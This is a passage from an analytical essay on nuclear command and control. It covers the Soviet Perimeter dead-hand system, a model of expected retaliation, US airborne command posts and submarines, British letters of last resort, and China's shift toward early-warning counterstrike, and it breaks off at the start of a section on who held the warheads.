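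Secrecy may have limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent. Moscow repeatedly told the world that retaliation was certain, which Danilevich said was meant to deter. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States how its command procedures guarded against decapitation. An American president who thought that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation might have been more willing to attack Moscow in a crisis. Perimeter could therefore make a Soviet leader more patient without making an American strike any less likely. It is unclear how much Washington knew, because the American officials who corroborated Blair's account in 1993 may have learned about the system years earlier.

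### The officers in the bunker

Perimeter gave a leader time to wait, but if Moscow was destroyed, the decision would fall to a handful of duty officers with no one to consult. According to a general who was present, when Brezhnev had to press a button in a 1972 exercise, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The officers in the bunker would have had to carry out a real launch, probably believing that their families were already dead.

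The officers would also have known very little. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could produce two of the signs on their checklist, the explosions and the loss of contact, so the two were not necessarily independent evidence. An accident there during a crisis might look from the bunker much like the beginning of an American attack. Requiring signs of a massive strike would help, but how much would depend on where the sensors were and how the officers interpreted the readings. Nothing on Hoffman's list required the officers to determine who was responsible or whether retaliation would still serve a purpose.

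The switch, the first item on the list, gives the best protection against such mistakes. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on. That is reassuring in peacetime, but the system would be on in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly increased. It was also unclear what counted as a crisis. Kataev said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night, whereas Danilevich remembered great tension but no war scare in the General Staff.

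Blair compared Perimeter with American predelegation, which applied under similar conditions. The American arrangement relied less on technology and gave authority to more people. Perimeter gave authority only after the leaders had switched the system on, so Moscow kept tighter control most of the time. But the American generals and admirals who received authority had staffs and some ability to find out what was happening, while the officers in the Soviet bunker had a checklist to follow.

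The officers could have refused to launch. After a massive attack, retaliation could no longer deter anyone, and an officer might well have decided that killing millions of Americans would achieve nothing. That possibility made an accidental war less likely, but it also made retaliation less certain, which is presumably why Surikov's sensors were appealing.

### Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise the system and keep it on constant combat alert. Yesin has since said that it is functioning and "has even been improved", without explaining what had changed. Some of the improvements may concern only the rockets. Blair had already reported that some command rockets were on mobile SS-25 launchers as well as in silos.

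Russia has been more open about its ordinary chain of command than about Perimeter. A new national defence centre in Moscow began operating in December 2014, and Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes the centre's nuclear section as acting on the decision of the country's highest political and military leaders. The description does not cover who would act if those leaders were dead. There is no public confirmation of whether officers still staff the bunker, how much discretion they would have, or whether a sensor trigger has been added since the Soviet period.

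Russia's declared policy has also moved away from the delay that Perimeter was supposed to allow. The 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to leave attackers uncertain, and he thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same. If he is wrong and Russian leaders now plan to launch on warning, Perimeter would serve only as insurance in case they died before giving the order.

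## The view that survivable forces removed the need for speed

One explanation of why the United States kept people in charge of launch starts from its efforts to protect its weapons as well as the launch order. If enough weapons and commanders can survive a first strike, a government does not have to fire before the first warhead lands. A faster rival then gains little over it, and the selection argument would fail at its first step.

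American planning changed in a way that fits this explanation. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the time Strategic Air Command expected to need to go to war fell from 45 days in the late 1940s to 15 minutes by the early 1960s. In their account, the trend reversed when the Kennedy administration became interested in a more cautious and selective response, and officials then looked for ways to buy time. As retaliatory forces came to depend less on warning to survive, warning mattered more for the minutes it gave decision-makers.

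### Counting what could retaliate

A government that rides out an attack can expect to retaliate with

*N* × *s* × *c* warheads,

where *N* is the number of warheads it had before the attack, *s* is the share that survives, and *c* is the probability that someone gives a valid order and the crews receive it. The numbers in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the three terms interact.

| Force | *N* | *s* | *c* | Expected retaliation |
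|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable weapons and vulnerable commanders | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| With submarines | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| With submarines and surviving commanders | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 475 |
| With submarines and an automatic order | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 495 |

Submarines add 200 warheads, and surviving commanders add another 225. Replacing those commanders with an automatic order adds only 20 more, so a government would be accepting the dangers of automatic launch for a gain of about four per cent.

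That last gain is small only because the commanders have already survived. A state with submarines but no protected commanders would go from 250 to 495 by automating, since an automatic order can substitute for a surviving commander. Submarines alone would therefore not have removed the temptation to automate. This may be why the idea of automatic retaliation got so far in the Soviet Union.

In the model, every surviving weapon is also equally easy to contact. But a submerged submarine is both the hardest weapon to destroy and the hardest to contact, so a navy that raises *s* has to work harder on *c*.

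### Weapons that could outlast an attack

The American Navy recognized early the value of hiding its forces. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a 1950s Navy study that concluded that only a nuclear-powered submarine could launch missiles with "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers". The first missiles would need a range of 1,150 miles, enough to reach Moscow from the Norwegian Sea. Only half of them had to land within four miles of the target, which was accurate enough to hit a large city but not to destroy a buried silo. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy, said that its aircraft carriers, as moving bases, spared it "expensive hardening, digging of holes in the ground, or airborne alerts".

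The Air Force could not hide its bases, so its bombers had to leave them to survive an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command kept about 65 B-52s in the air, carrying more than 200 weapons, and reached that level within a day. It also scattered its B-47s among civilian and military airfields. No American warning system faced Cuba, so a missile from there might have destroyed even bombers that were ready to take off in 15 minutes. But crews had to keep loading and unloading weapons as aircraft rotated between air and ground, and the airborne alert returned to a training level when the crisis ended.

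Hardening protected silo missiles only until the other side's missiles became accurate. Silo missiles can't move, so they survive only if the silo can withstand the blast that reaches it. If *r* is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo, and *e* is the distance from the target within which half of an attacker's warheads land, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is about 1 − 0.5^(*r*²/*e*²). This is 50% when the two distances are equal. Close to an explosion, pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so making a silo eight times stronger halves *r* and cuts the chance to about 16%. If the attacker then halves *e*, the chance returns to 50%, and halving *e* again raises it to 94%.

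On 7 September 1979 Jimmy Carter announced another plan to protect land-based missiles. Each of 200 MX missiles would move among 23 shelters on specially built roads, at a projected cost of $33 billion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume IV*. An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have had to aim at all 4,600. The United States never built the system. The Soviet Union did put missiles on trucks, which was one of Danilevich's reasons for thinking automatic launch unnecessary.

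### Commanders who could outlast an attack

Protecting the people who give the launch order proved harder than protecting the weapons. In January 1962 Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, proposed a command centre 3,000 to 4,000 feet underground near the Pentagon, built to withstand direct hits. He suggested that McNamara might work there for a day every week or two, so that someone with authority would survive a surprise attack. In late 1963 McNamara recommended starting construction, with room for either 50 or 300 people. The Joint Chiefs doubted that the occupants would be able to communicate with the forces after an attack, and the proposal got no further than the White House.

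The military relied more on aircraft, since an enemy cannot aim at a moving plane in advance. Looking Glass, Strategic Air Command's flying command post, went on ground alert in Nebraska in July 1960. A Looking Glass plane was in the air at every moment from 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990 (Boensch 2024, *The Airborne Command Post System*). Each plane carried a general and a battle staff of nine. By June 1963 the network had 17 command planes and 36 aircraft that relayed messages between Washington, the headquarters and the forces.

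The general's powers grew in December 1964. Before then, he could raise the forces' readiness or launch bombers under Positive Control only after checking that none of his superiors could do so. Under the new procedure, he automatically became acting commander if the plane lost contact with the ground command system and those aboard saw a nuclear explosion over headquarters. These conditions resemble the checklist in Perimeter's bunker, but meeting them only put the general in command. According to Wainstein and colleagues, he still needed a valid message from the Joint Chiefs to order an attack.

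Blair goes further, saying that the general aboard Looking Glass had advance authority to retaliate. Wainstein and colleagues describe predelegation as a question officials kept studying without resolving, although presidents had secretly approved it years earlier. Their description of the general's powers may therefore be incomplete, and *c* may have been higher in the 1960s than their history suggests.

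A command plane was of little use if nobody on the ground could carry out its orders. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles depended on 100 underground launch centres, five for each squadron of 50. Kuehn (2017), in *ALCS celebrates 50 years*, points out that the Soviet Union could have disabled the whole force by destroying those 100 centres, without hitting a single silo. In the model's terms, *s* would have stayed close to 1 for these missiles while *c* fell almost to zero. From 31 May 1967, a small missile crew aboard a command plane could launch them by radio. To be sure of stopping the force, an attacker then had to destroy 1,100 targets instead of 100.

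Accounts differ on how well airborne launch control worked. Wainstein and colleagues write that a plane could address only one squadron at a time, had to be within its line of sight, and needed the cooperation of at least one surviving launch centre. A single plane might have taken several hours to cover the whole force. Kuehn says that airborne crews could launch the missiles even after the loss of every launch centre. Boensch adds that they could take over only if the ground crews were dead or gave them access. Engineers may have changed the system after the period Wainstein and colleagues cover. But as long as it needed a surviving centre, an attack on all 100 could have prevented the missiles from being launched.

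The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a backup for sending the launch order. It went into service in its main form in 1967, with six Minuteman missiles that each carried a recorder and a radio transmitter. A crew would record the order and fire the missile, which would broadcast it along a path covering most of Strategic Air Command's bases. If the underground centres were destroyed, Strategic Air Command counted on Looking Glass to insert the order and launch the rockets. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had copied this kind of system.

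Submarines needed a separate link because ordinary radio waves fade quickly in seawater. The US Navy's relay aircraft, known as TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"), have flown since 1963, at first as converted Hercules transports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for the E-130J TACAMO aircraft*. Báo Mới's *Hải quân Mỹ chi 1,13 tỉ USD đặt thêm 3 máy bay* (2026) describes how the present aircraft, the E-6B, reaches a submarine. It trails two wires, about 8.5 and 1.5 kilometres long, and flies slow, tight circles above 6,000 metres so that the longer wire hangs almost straight down. The wires transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate about 18 metres of water. The signal carries little data, but enough for a short launch order. The crew receives, verifies and retransmits orders given by others.

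Since October 1998 the E-6B has also done the work of Looking Glass, including airborne missile launch.

### Letters of last resort

Britain has prepared for an attack that destroys its government with relatively little equipment. It keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so a single vessel may carry nearly all of the force that would survive a first strike. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so only the prime minister who wrote them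 knows what they said.

The letter of last resort on a British missile submarine does not save time, because the submarine doesn't need to hurry. An attack on London would not put it in immediate danger, so its commander could spend hours or days listening for signs that a government still existed. The officers in the bunker of the Soviet Perimeter system would have had much less time to wait, since further strikes might have destroyed the missiles they were supposed to launch.

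Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode also carries out a choice that a leader made in advance. On the British submarine, however, a person must decide whether the event the prime minister had in mind has happened, and other crew members must cooperate to fire. The commander could misread a long silence, and the letter might be badly out of date by the time anyone opened it. It might also say not to retaliate, in which case *c* would be zero, but an enemy could not know this beforehand, so the threat would still deter.

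The method suits Britain because its deterrent consists of a few submarines and a threat of delayed retaliation. O'Brien recommended such letters to the United States, but they would work poorly for a prompt attack on hundreds of military targets, in which bombers, silo missiles and submarines must be timed to avoid one another.

### Why the United States still wanted speed

The United States wrote launch on warning into its war plan in 1979, even though it had kept missile submarines at sea for almost two decades. That is hard to explain if survivable forces had removed the need for speed.

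One possible reason, based on the model, is that launching before the enemy's warheads land raises *s*, because the missiles have already left their silos. If 90% of the 1,000 warheads were launched in time, the United States would have 900 to use, compared with an expected 475 if it waited. The case for waiting therefore depends on 475 being enough and the other 425 adding little to deterrence.

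American officials disagreed about whether survivable forces removed the need for speed. General Curtis LeMay, when he ran Strategic Air Command, argued in a speech described by Burr that professional soldiers feared losing their nuclear forces more than losing their cities. His plan called for immediate attacks on 954 targets, including bomber forces, headquarters and weapons stores. Destroying bombers before they take off requires speed. McNamara reportedly opposed launching on warning, but he also rejected a "minimum deterrence" force built around submarine missiles. He helped to develop the idea of assured destruction, which set the size of the American force by the damage it could inflict after absorbing a first strike, so a government with that aim could wait before responding.

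Automation would have been worth more to a government that planned to launch on warning than the original table suggests. Suppose a president decided in time 70% of the time, and the country otherwise retaliated with the 475 warheads that survived the attack. Expected retaliation would be 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 475, or about 770 warheads. A machine that launched in time 99% of the time would raise this to about 900. The gain of roughly 120 warheads is six times the gain from automating retaliation after an attack.

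Survivable forces therefore explain why a president could risk hesitating, but they do not fully explain why the United States left the launch-on-warning decision to a president rather than automating it. Keeping a person in that decision could mean losing warheads that an automatic system would have launched in time. Submarines made that loss easier to bear, since a president who ran out of time would still have had weapons to retaliate with.

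### How well the command system was protected

The value of 0.95 for *c* is also open to challenge. Wainstein and colleagues report that by about 1970 almost every part of the American command structure was vulnerable, and that a careful Soviet attack on the warning system might have made retaliation impossible. They add that the capability never seemed to become more certain, however much money went into it. Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter after visiting NORAD in August 1978 that command and communications needed significant improvement, and an exercise that October, code-named Nifty Nugget, increased concern among Carter's advisers.

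Some of this pessimism came from judging the command system by a harder task than retaliation. Officials who wanted a flexible response needed commanders to assess the damage, choose new targets and stay in contact with their forces after the first exchange. Looking Glass, with about 900 square feet of floor space and no computers suited to the work, could do little of this. Retaliation required only passing on a prepared launch order, which was much simpler. However, the most pessimistic assessments applied even to this basic ability to retaliate.

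If the pessimists were right and *c* was only 0.5, an automatic order would have added about 245 warheads to the average retaliation, so the protection of commanders could not explain why the United States did without one. But a Soviet leader would have cared about the possible outcomes as well as the average. With *s* and *c* both at 0.5, an attack would bring no retaliation half the time and about 500 warheads the other half. Few leaders would accept an even chance of losing their country, so a command system run by people could be quite unreliable and still deter an attack.

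The United States is replacing the aircraft that *c* depends on. The Navy plans to buy 31 E-130Js, another version of the Hercules, to take over the submarine relay from 16 ageing E-6Bs, at a total cost of about $22.7 billion, according to Báo Mới. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in July 2026 that the decision to begin production had slipped by about a year, to April 2029. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*, reports that contractors are trying to make the communications equipment light enough for the new aircraft. The E-130J will fly lower and more slowly than the E-6B but can use smaller airfields, which would make it harder to destroy on the ground. In November 2026 the Navy ordered three more test aircraft for $1.13 billion, according to UA.News' *US Navy allocates $1.13bn for three E-130J aircraft* (2026).

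The E-130J will not be able to launch land-based missiles, so the Air Force needs a separate successor to Looking Glass, which is at a very early stage. The E-4C, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct American forces, may be part of the answer. It first flew on 7 August 2025, and the manufacturer has a $13 billion contract to deliver five by July 2036 (Military Times, *Flight tests begin on US Air Force’s new ‘doomsday plane’*, 2025). The old system still works. In September 2026 a crew aboard an E-6B sent test launch commands to silos in Montana that engineers had isolated from the rest of the force (Eurasia Review, *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026).

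All of these aircraft carry people to receive or send orders. But Looking Glass is no longer always in the air. DVIDS's *USSTRATCOM Looking Glass team visits Keesler AFB*, an official account from February 2026, describes a mix of airborne and ground alert. A plane on the ground survives only if its crew gets enough warning to take off, so this part of the command system depends more on speed than it did before 1990.

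### Whether submarines can stay hidden

Better ways of finding submarines could reduce *s* again. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate", according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020). The study looked as far ahead as the 2050s, when submarines now entering service will still be at sea.

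Since then AI has made the prediction seem more urgent. In 2025 Chinese researchers claimed that an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI could cut submarines’ survival chance*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare. The system also relies partly on sonar buoys that helicopters drop, so somebody must already know roughly where to look, and escaping such a hunt is a different problem from staying hidden in an ocean. City St George’s' *AI, drone ships and new sensors* argues more broadly that AI and large numbers of drones will leave submarines fewer places to hide.

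The most detailed recent assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), is more reassuring. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, offered a real but incremental improvement. He judged that none of the technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine fleets that are survivable today. Warmer water may even help submarines, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*, because it changes how sound travels and creates "shadow zones" where sonar cannot find them. Sanchez and the Australian team could both be right, because they looked at different periods.

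The survival of a submarine force depends as much on the number of submarines at sea as on the enemy's sensors. Suppose an enemy had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each submarine, independently of the others. A navy with eight on patrol would have a 34% chance that at least one survived, compared with 5% for a navy with only one. The same advance in detection would therefore threaten Britain, which usually has one on patrol, sooner than the United States.

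Survivability also depends on geography. Russian and Chinese missile submarines operate close to home, so an enemy would not have to search a whole ocean for them (Stefanick 2025). Both countries compensate by making those waters dangerous for anyone hunting the submarines. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's interview with Chris McGuire, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. The model gives some support to that contrast if Russia's commanders are also easier to kill, because an automatic order adds most where *c* is low.

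Precise conventional weapons could threaten silos, mobile missiles and command posts without the attacker using nuclear weapons first. The country attacked would have trouble telling whether the strikes were the start of an attempt to disarm it. American commanders have long been interested in such weapons. Near the end of Reagan's first term, General Bennie Davis, then head of Strategic Air Command, proposed highly accurate non-nuclear weapons to strengthen deterrence.

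If *s* fell back to 0.1 while commanders remained well protected, expected retaliation would drop from 475 warheads to 95. An automatic order sent after the attack would raise it only to 99, because no order can launch weapons that the attack has destroyed. Firing before the attack landed could save far more warheads from destruction. Lower survivability would therefore increase the pressure for launch on warning much more than the pressure for a dead hand.

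## China's low-alert posture and its move toward faster warning

China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and then spent decades facing far larger American and Soviet arsenals with a small force and no effective way to detect incoming missiles. It kept its warheads apart from its missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If vulnerable forces push a government toward launch on warning, China should have adopted it early, so it is among the cases that fit the selection argument worst. But China is now building silos, satellites and radars that could let it fire before an attack landed.

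### Deterrence through doubt

*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) describes China's approach as threatening a credible second strike with the fewest weapons possible. It also says that for more than three decades after its 1964 nuclear test, China had neither the forces nor the doctrine to overcome its vulnerability to a first strike. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear forces, once estimated the stockpile at about 200 warheads, half what analysts had previously assumed.

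A nuclear force that an enemy could probably destroy may still deter an attack, because the attacker would still risk losing a city. Before its recent expansion, China had 18 silos for its DF-5 intercontinental missile. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 18 missiles, independently of the others, there would be a 60% chance that at least one survived. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.4% chance of destroying each one. Tunnels and mobile launchers add to the doubt, since an attacker cannot be sure of having found every missile.

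This kind of deterrence does not need speed, because a surviving missile threatens an attacker as much the next day as in the first half-hour, provided someone can still order its launch. China could therefore keep its forces at what it calls a "moderate" level of alert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think nearly all Chinese warheads are in storage, either at regional sites or in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains, under the control of the Central Military Commission.

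Analysts describe China's preparations to retaliate as a day-to-day condition followed by three rising levels, during which missile bases speed up their work and move to maximum readiness. A preparatory order would then give units their timing and instructions, and a formal order would authorise the launch. At the highest level, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once the formal order arrives from the Central Military Commission. This is not predelegation, because a commander who heard nothing from Beijing would have no authority to fire.

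The low-alert posture is vulnerable to a surprise attack on the warhead storage sites, which are far fewer than the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues answer that an attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, perhaps a conventional war, which would leave time to fit the warheads. China therefore relied on political signs that might come days ahead, while the United States relied on sensors that gave it minutes of warning. China's approach is reasonable, but it has not been tested.

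China's official language fits its low-alert posture. China pledges no first use "at any time and under any circumstances", and in its April 2026 report to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it says it will counterattack if it "suffers a nuclear attack". The pledge may be less absolute in practice, because Chinese officials have privately said they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

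Much of what outsiders know about the doctrine comes from Chinese military textbooks. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who conducted over 200 interviews for a book on Chinese strategy, says in ChinaTalk's *China's nuclear shadow* that anyone could buy some of these in certain Chinese bookshops a decade or more ago. The textbooks are better evidence of what the armed forces teach their officers than of what the leadership would do. The 2020 edition of one, *The Science of Military Strategy*, calls for "survival protection" of the land-based nuclear forces, which includes training soldiers to do one another's jobs so that a unit can still fire after losing some of them. It also calls for nuclear counterattack and conventional strike forces to work more closely together.

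Fravel and Medeiros give two reasons why China tolerated its vulnerability for so long. Its leaders had settled beliefs about what nuclear weapons were for and how little deterrence required, and organisational and political constraints made it hard to develop new doctrine. These constraints make China a slightly weaker example of calm judgement, since a military that cannot easily change its doctrine may only appear restrained.

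### Silos, satellites and submarines

Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. The Yumen field has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90. China is also adding 30 silos for the liquid-fuel DF-5. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

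The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), links the silos to an "early warning counterstrike", which means much the same as launch on warning. The department judges that China "probably made progress" toward this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, for a likely total of five. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then check the satellite report, so China is acquiring both kinds of sensor that American practice requires to confirm an attack.

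If an American land-based missile took 30 minutes to arrive, the alert took four minutes to reach Chinese leaders, and Chinese missiles needed seven minutes to reach a safe height, as RAND once estimated for Minuteman, the leaders would have about 19 minutes to decide. If a submarine-launched missile arrived in 15 minutes, they would have about four. Both estimates are rough because the seven-minute figure is for an American missile of the 1970s.

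China has also practised firing quickly. In December 2024 its forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the US Department of Defense took as a sign that China could rapidly launch missiles from many silos. In a November 2021 exercise described by Kristensen and colleagues, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. The Chinese account did not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

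China's missile submarines could reduce any pressure to launch its land-based missiles early, but for now they do little to reduce it. The six in service are noisy by American and Russian standards, and even their newest missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where China might shelter the submarines in a war.

### What outsiders can see

The silos are clearly visible in commercial satellite images, but their contents are much harder to establish. Most of the alarm about China's alert level depends on what the silos contain.

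| Subject | Observed or reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| New silo fields | 320 silos, with construction continuing | The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100; Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial images |
| Warheads on missiles | No public confirmation | A small number, perhaps during exercises or on submarines |
| Submarine patrols | All six submarines in port or at the shipyard on 8 March 2026 | "Near-continuous" patrols since 2021 |
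| Warning satellites | Launches into high orbit | Infrared sensors that can detect missiles |
| Rapid launches in December 2024 | Several missiles fired from a training centre, according to the Pentagon | Preparation for an early warning counterstrike |

A loaded silo may still hold a missile without a warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China had about 34 warheads on missiles in January 2026, with "considerable uncertainty". The figure depends partly on private remarks by American officials about submarines. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The recent purges of Rocket Force commanders make it less likely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times.

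The size of the stockpile is uncertain too. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620 warheads, roughly three times the number the Pentagon gave in 2020. To match the Pentagon's current total to the missiles they can see, they had to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their estimate depends partly on the American one. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, publishes tables that summarise work by the same researchers, so they are not a separate count.

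The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reports that production slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista. China would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. American intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon put the number in 2020 in the low 200s.

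### Late arrival or added option

The selection argument could still hold if China felt the pressure for speed all along but lacked the money and technology to respond. On this reading, China now has both and is doing what the United States did in the 1970s. Asia Times took this view in December 2025, when it described a decisive shift toward a "hair-trigger nuclear posture". Imitation is a plausible motive. Washington and Moscow have both insisted for years that the ability to launch before an attack lands is necessary and stabilising, and Kristensen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that China would want something similar.

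A lack of money and expertise explains China's lack of early warning better than it explains its small arsenal. According to Fravel and Medeiros, both became available for modernisation after the early 1980s, yet leaders' beliefs continued to keep the force small. China began building its missile silo fields almost forty years later. But a country that could afford more missiles in the 1980s could not necessarily build infrared warning satellites.

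A change in the threat would explain the timing better. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that new American capabilities might push China either to enlarge its force or to abandon its strategy for something like launch on warning. *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, the Belfer Center's summary of their argument, predicted that China would expand only modestly and keep its second-strike posture. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, so the prediction about size was wrong, but the one about posture is still in dispute.

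Fear of American AI may now be adding to the pressure. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers worried that AI could help the United States locate and strike China's missiles (reported in Stanciuc, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing thought that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, 2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the president's deliberation, which alone may take seven minutes. The review found no proof that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles, but even exaggerated fears could push Chinese planners toward firing early.

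On a more reassuring reading, China is adding an option while keeping its old restraint. Kristensen and colleagues argue that the silos and sensors could equally be meant to help China disperse its forces in a crisis and launch quickly if necessary, without launching first or on warning. The silos may also reduce the need for haste. Attacking all 350 new silos with two warheads each would take 700 warheads, well over a third of those the United States has deployed, and the attacker would not know which silos were empty. China also still fields mobile missiles, which would be less useful if it had decided to rely on launching from silos before impact.

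In Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. That explanation has little to do with speed, since a government with that worry would want a large and visible arsenal but not necessarily a fast one. Zhao also thinks China's approach was never as philosophically distinctive as outsiders believed, which is a reason not to treat its earlier restraint as permanent.

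Even as an option, launch on warning strains China's no-first-use pledge, and Cunningham and Fravel class it as a first-use posture. A Chinese official could reply that a country under missile attack has not struck first, but this is true only if the warning is right. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have started the war. Even a real incoming missile might be carrying a conventional warhead, which an infrared satellite cannot tell from a nuclear one. China promises to respond when it "suffers" a nuclear attack, but that wording leaves unclear whether a missile in flight is enough.

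On either reading, a human would still give the order. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes automation of parts of the command system, and the US Department of Defense expects the new sensors to inform "a command authority", who would then decide. China has also affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. So even if China is giving in to the pressure for speed, it is doing so as the United States did, by speeding up warning and leaving the decision to humans.

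The location of China's warheads would be the best evidence of how far it has moved toward launch on warning. A silo missile without a warhead cannot be used to retaliate on warning, however good the satellites are. Regular shipments from the central store to the silo fields, followed by signs that crews kept warheads on the missiles in peacetime, would be strong evidence of a launch-on-warning posture. Storage near the silos would be weaker evidence, because a government that planned to arm its missiles only in a crisis would also want the warheads close by. The underground installations at Yumen and Hami could serve either purpose.

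Exercises could also help, if outsiders learned how they ended. If silo crews fired before impact in every drill, that would suggest launching had become the expected response. Drills in which leaders received a warning and chose to wait would suggest that they still had a real choice. Satellite images cannot show that choice, and interviews may not reveal it either because, as Zhao notes, many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

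## The view that leaders were protecting their own power

Missile submarines let a government take its time after an attack, but they don't explain why leaders were so reluctant to share the decision to launch. One explanation is that they wanted nobody else to have that much power. Anyone who can launch nuclear weapons can start, or threaten to start, a war the leader did not choose. On this view, a leader guards launch authority for the same reason medieval kings disliked barons with private armies, and would object to a machine that somebody else might control as much as to a general.

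This explanation assumes only that leaders want to stay in charge. It does not require them to have scruples about killing millions or doubts about sensors, so it could account for similar behaviour by governments with few values in common. It also predicts that leaders will keep tight control in peacetime, when their rivals are mostly domestic, and loosen it only when they expect an enemy to kill them or cut them off from their forces.

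### Assertive and delegative command

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, also supplied the terms specialists usually use for this choice. Under assertive command, leaders physically prevent officers from using the weapons until the last moment, by storing the warheads elsewhere or withholding the codes. Under delegative command, leaders give officers working weapons and trust them to wait for an order. A captain with an armed missile and strict instructions not to fire it is under delegative command, because he is able to launch it even though he isn't authorized to.

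Feaver's article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* appeared in the winter of 1992-93, when reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce. He therefore used the general pressures on a state to infer which command system it would probably adopt. Short warning and vulnerable weapons push a state towards delegative command, because an order that arrives too late is useless, while distrust between political leaders and the military pushes it towards assertive command.

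A leader may want assertive command but be too weak to impose it. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, allows for this by treating the autonomy of the armed forces as a separate cause, alongside domestic threats to the regime and a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces. His cases are India, Pakistan and Britain. India has an assertive system, while Pakistan has left primary responsibility to its army. Given Pakistan's history of coups, a prime minister there would have good reason to keep warheads away from the generals, but the generals have usually been more powerful.

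Narang (2020) suggests that some states may change their command arrangements as a crisis develops, because they cannot risk their weapons failing when they need them most. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argued that every state gives up the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, whether or not it also gives up the authority. If he is right, states differ mainly in when they give up that ability.

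### Who held the warheads

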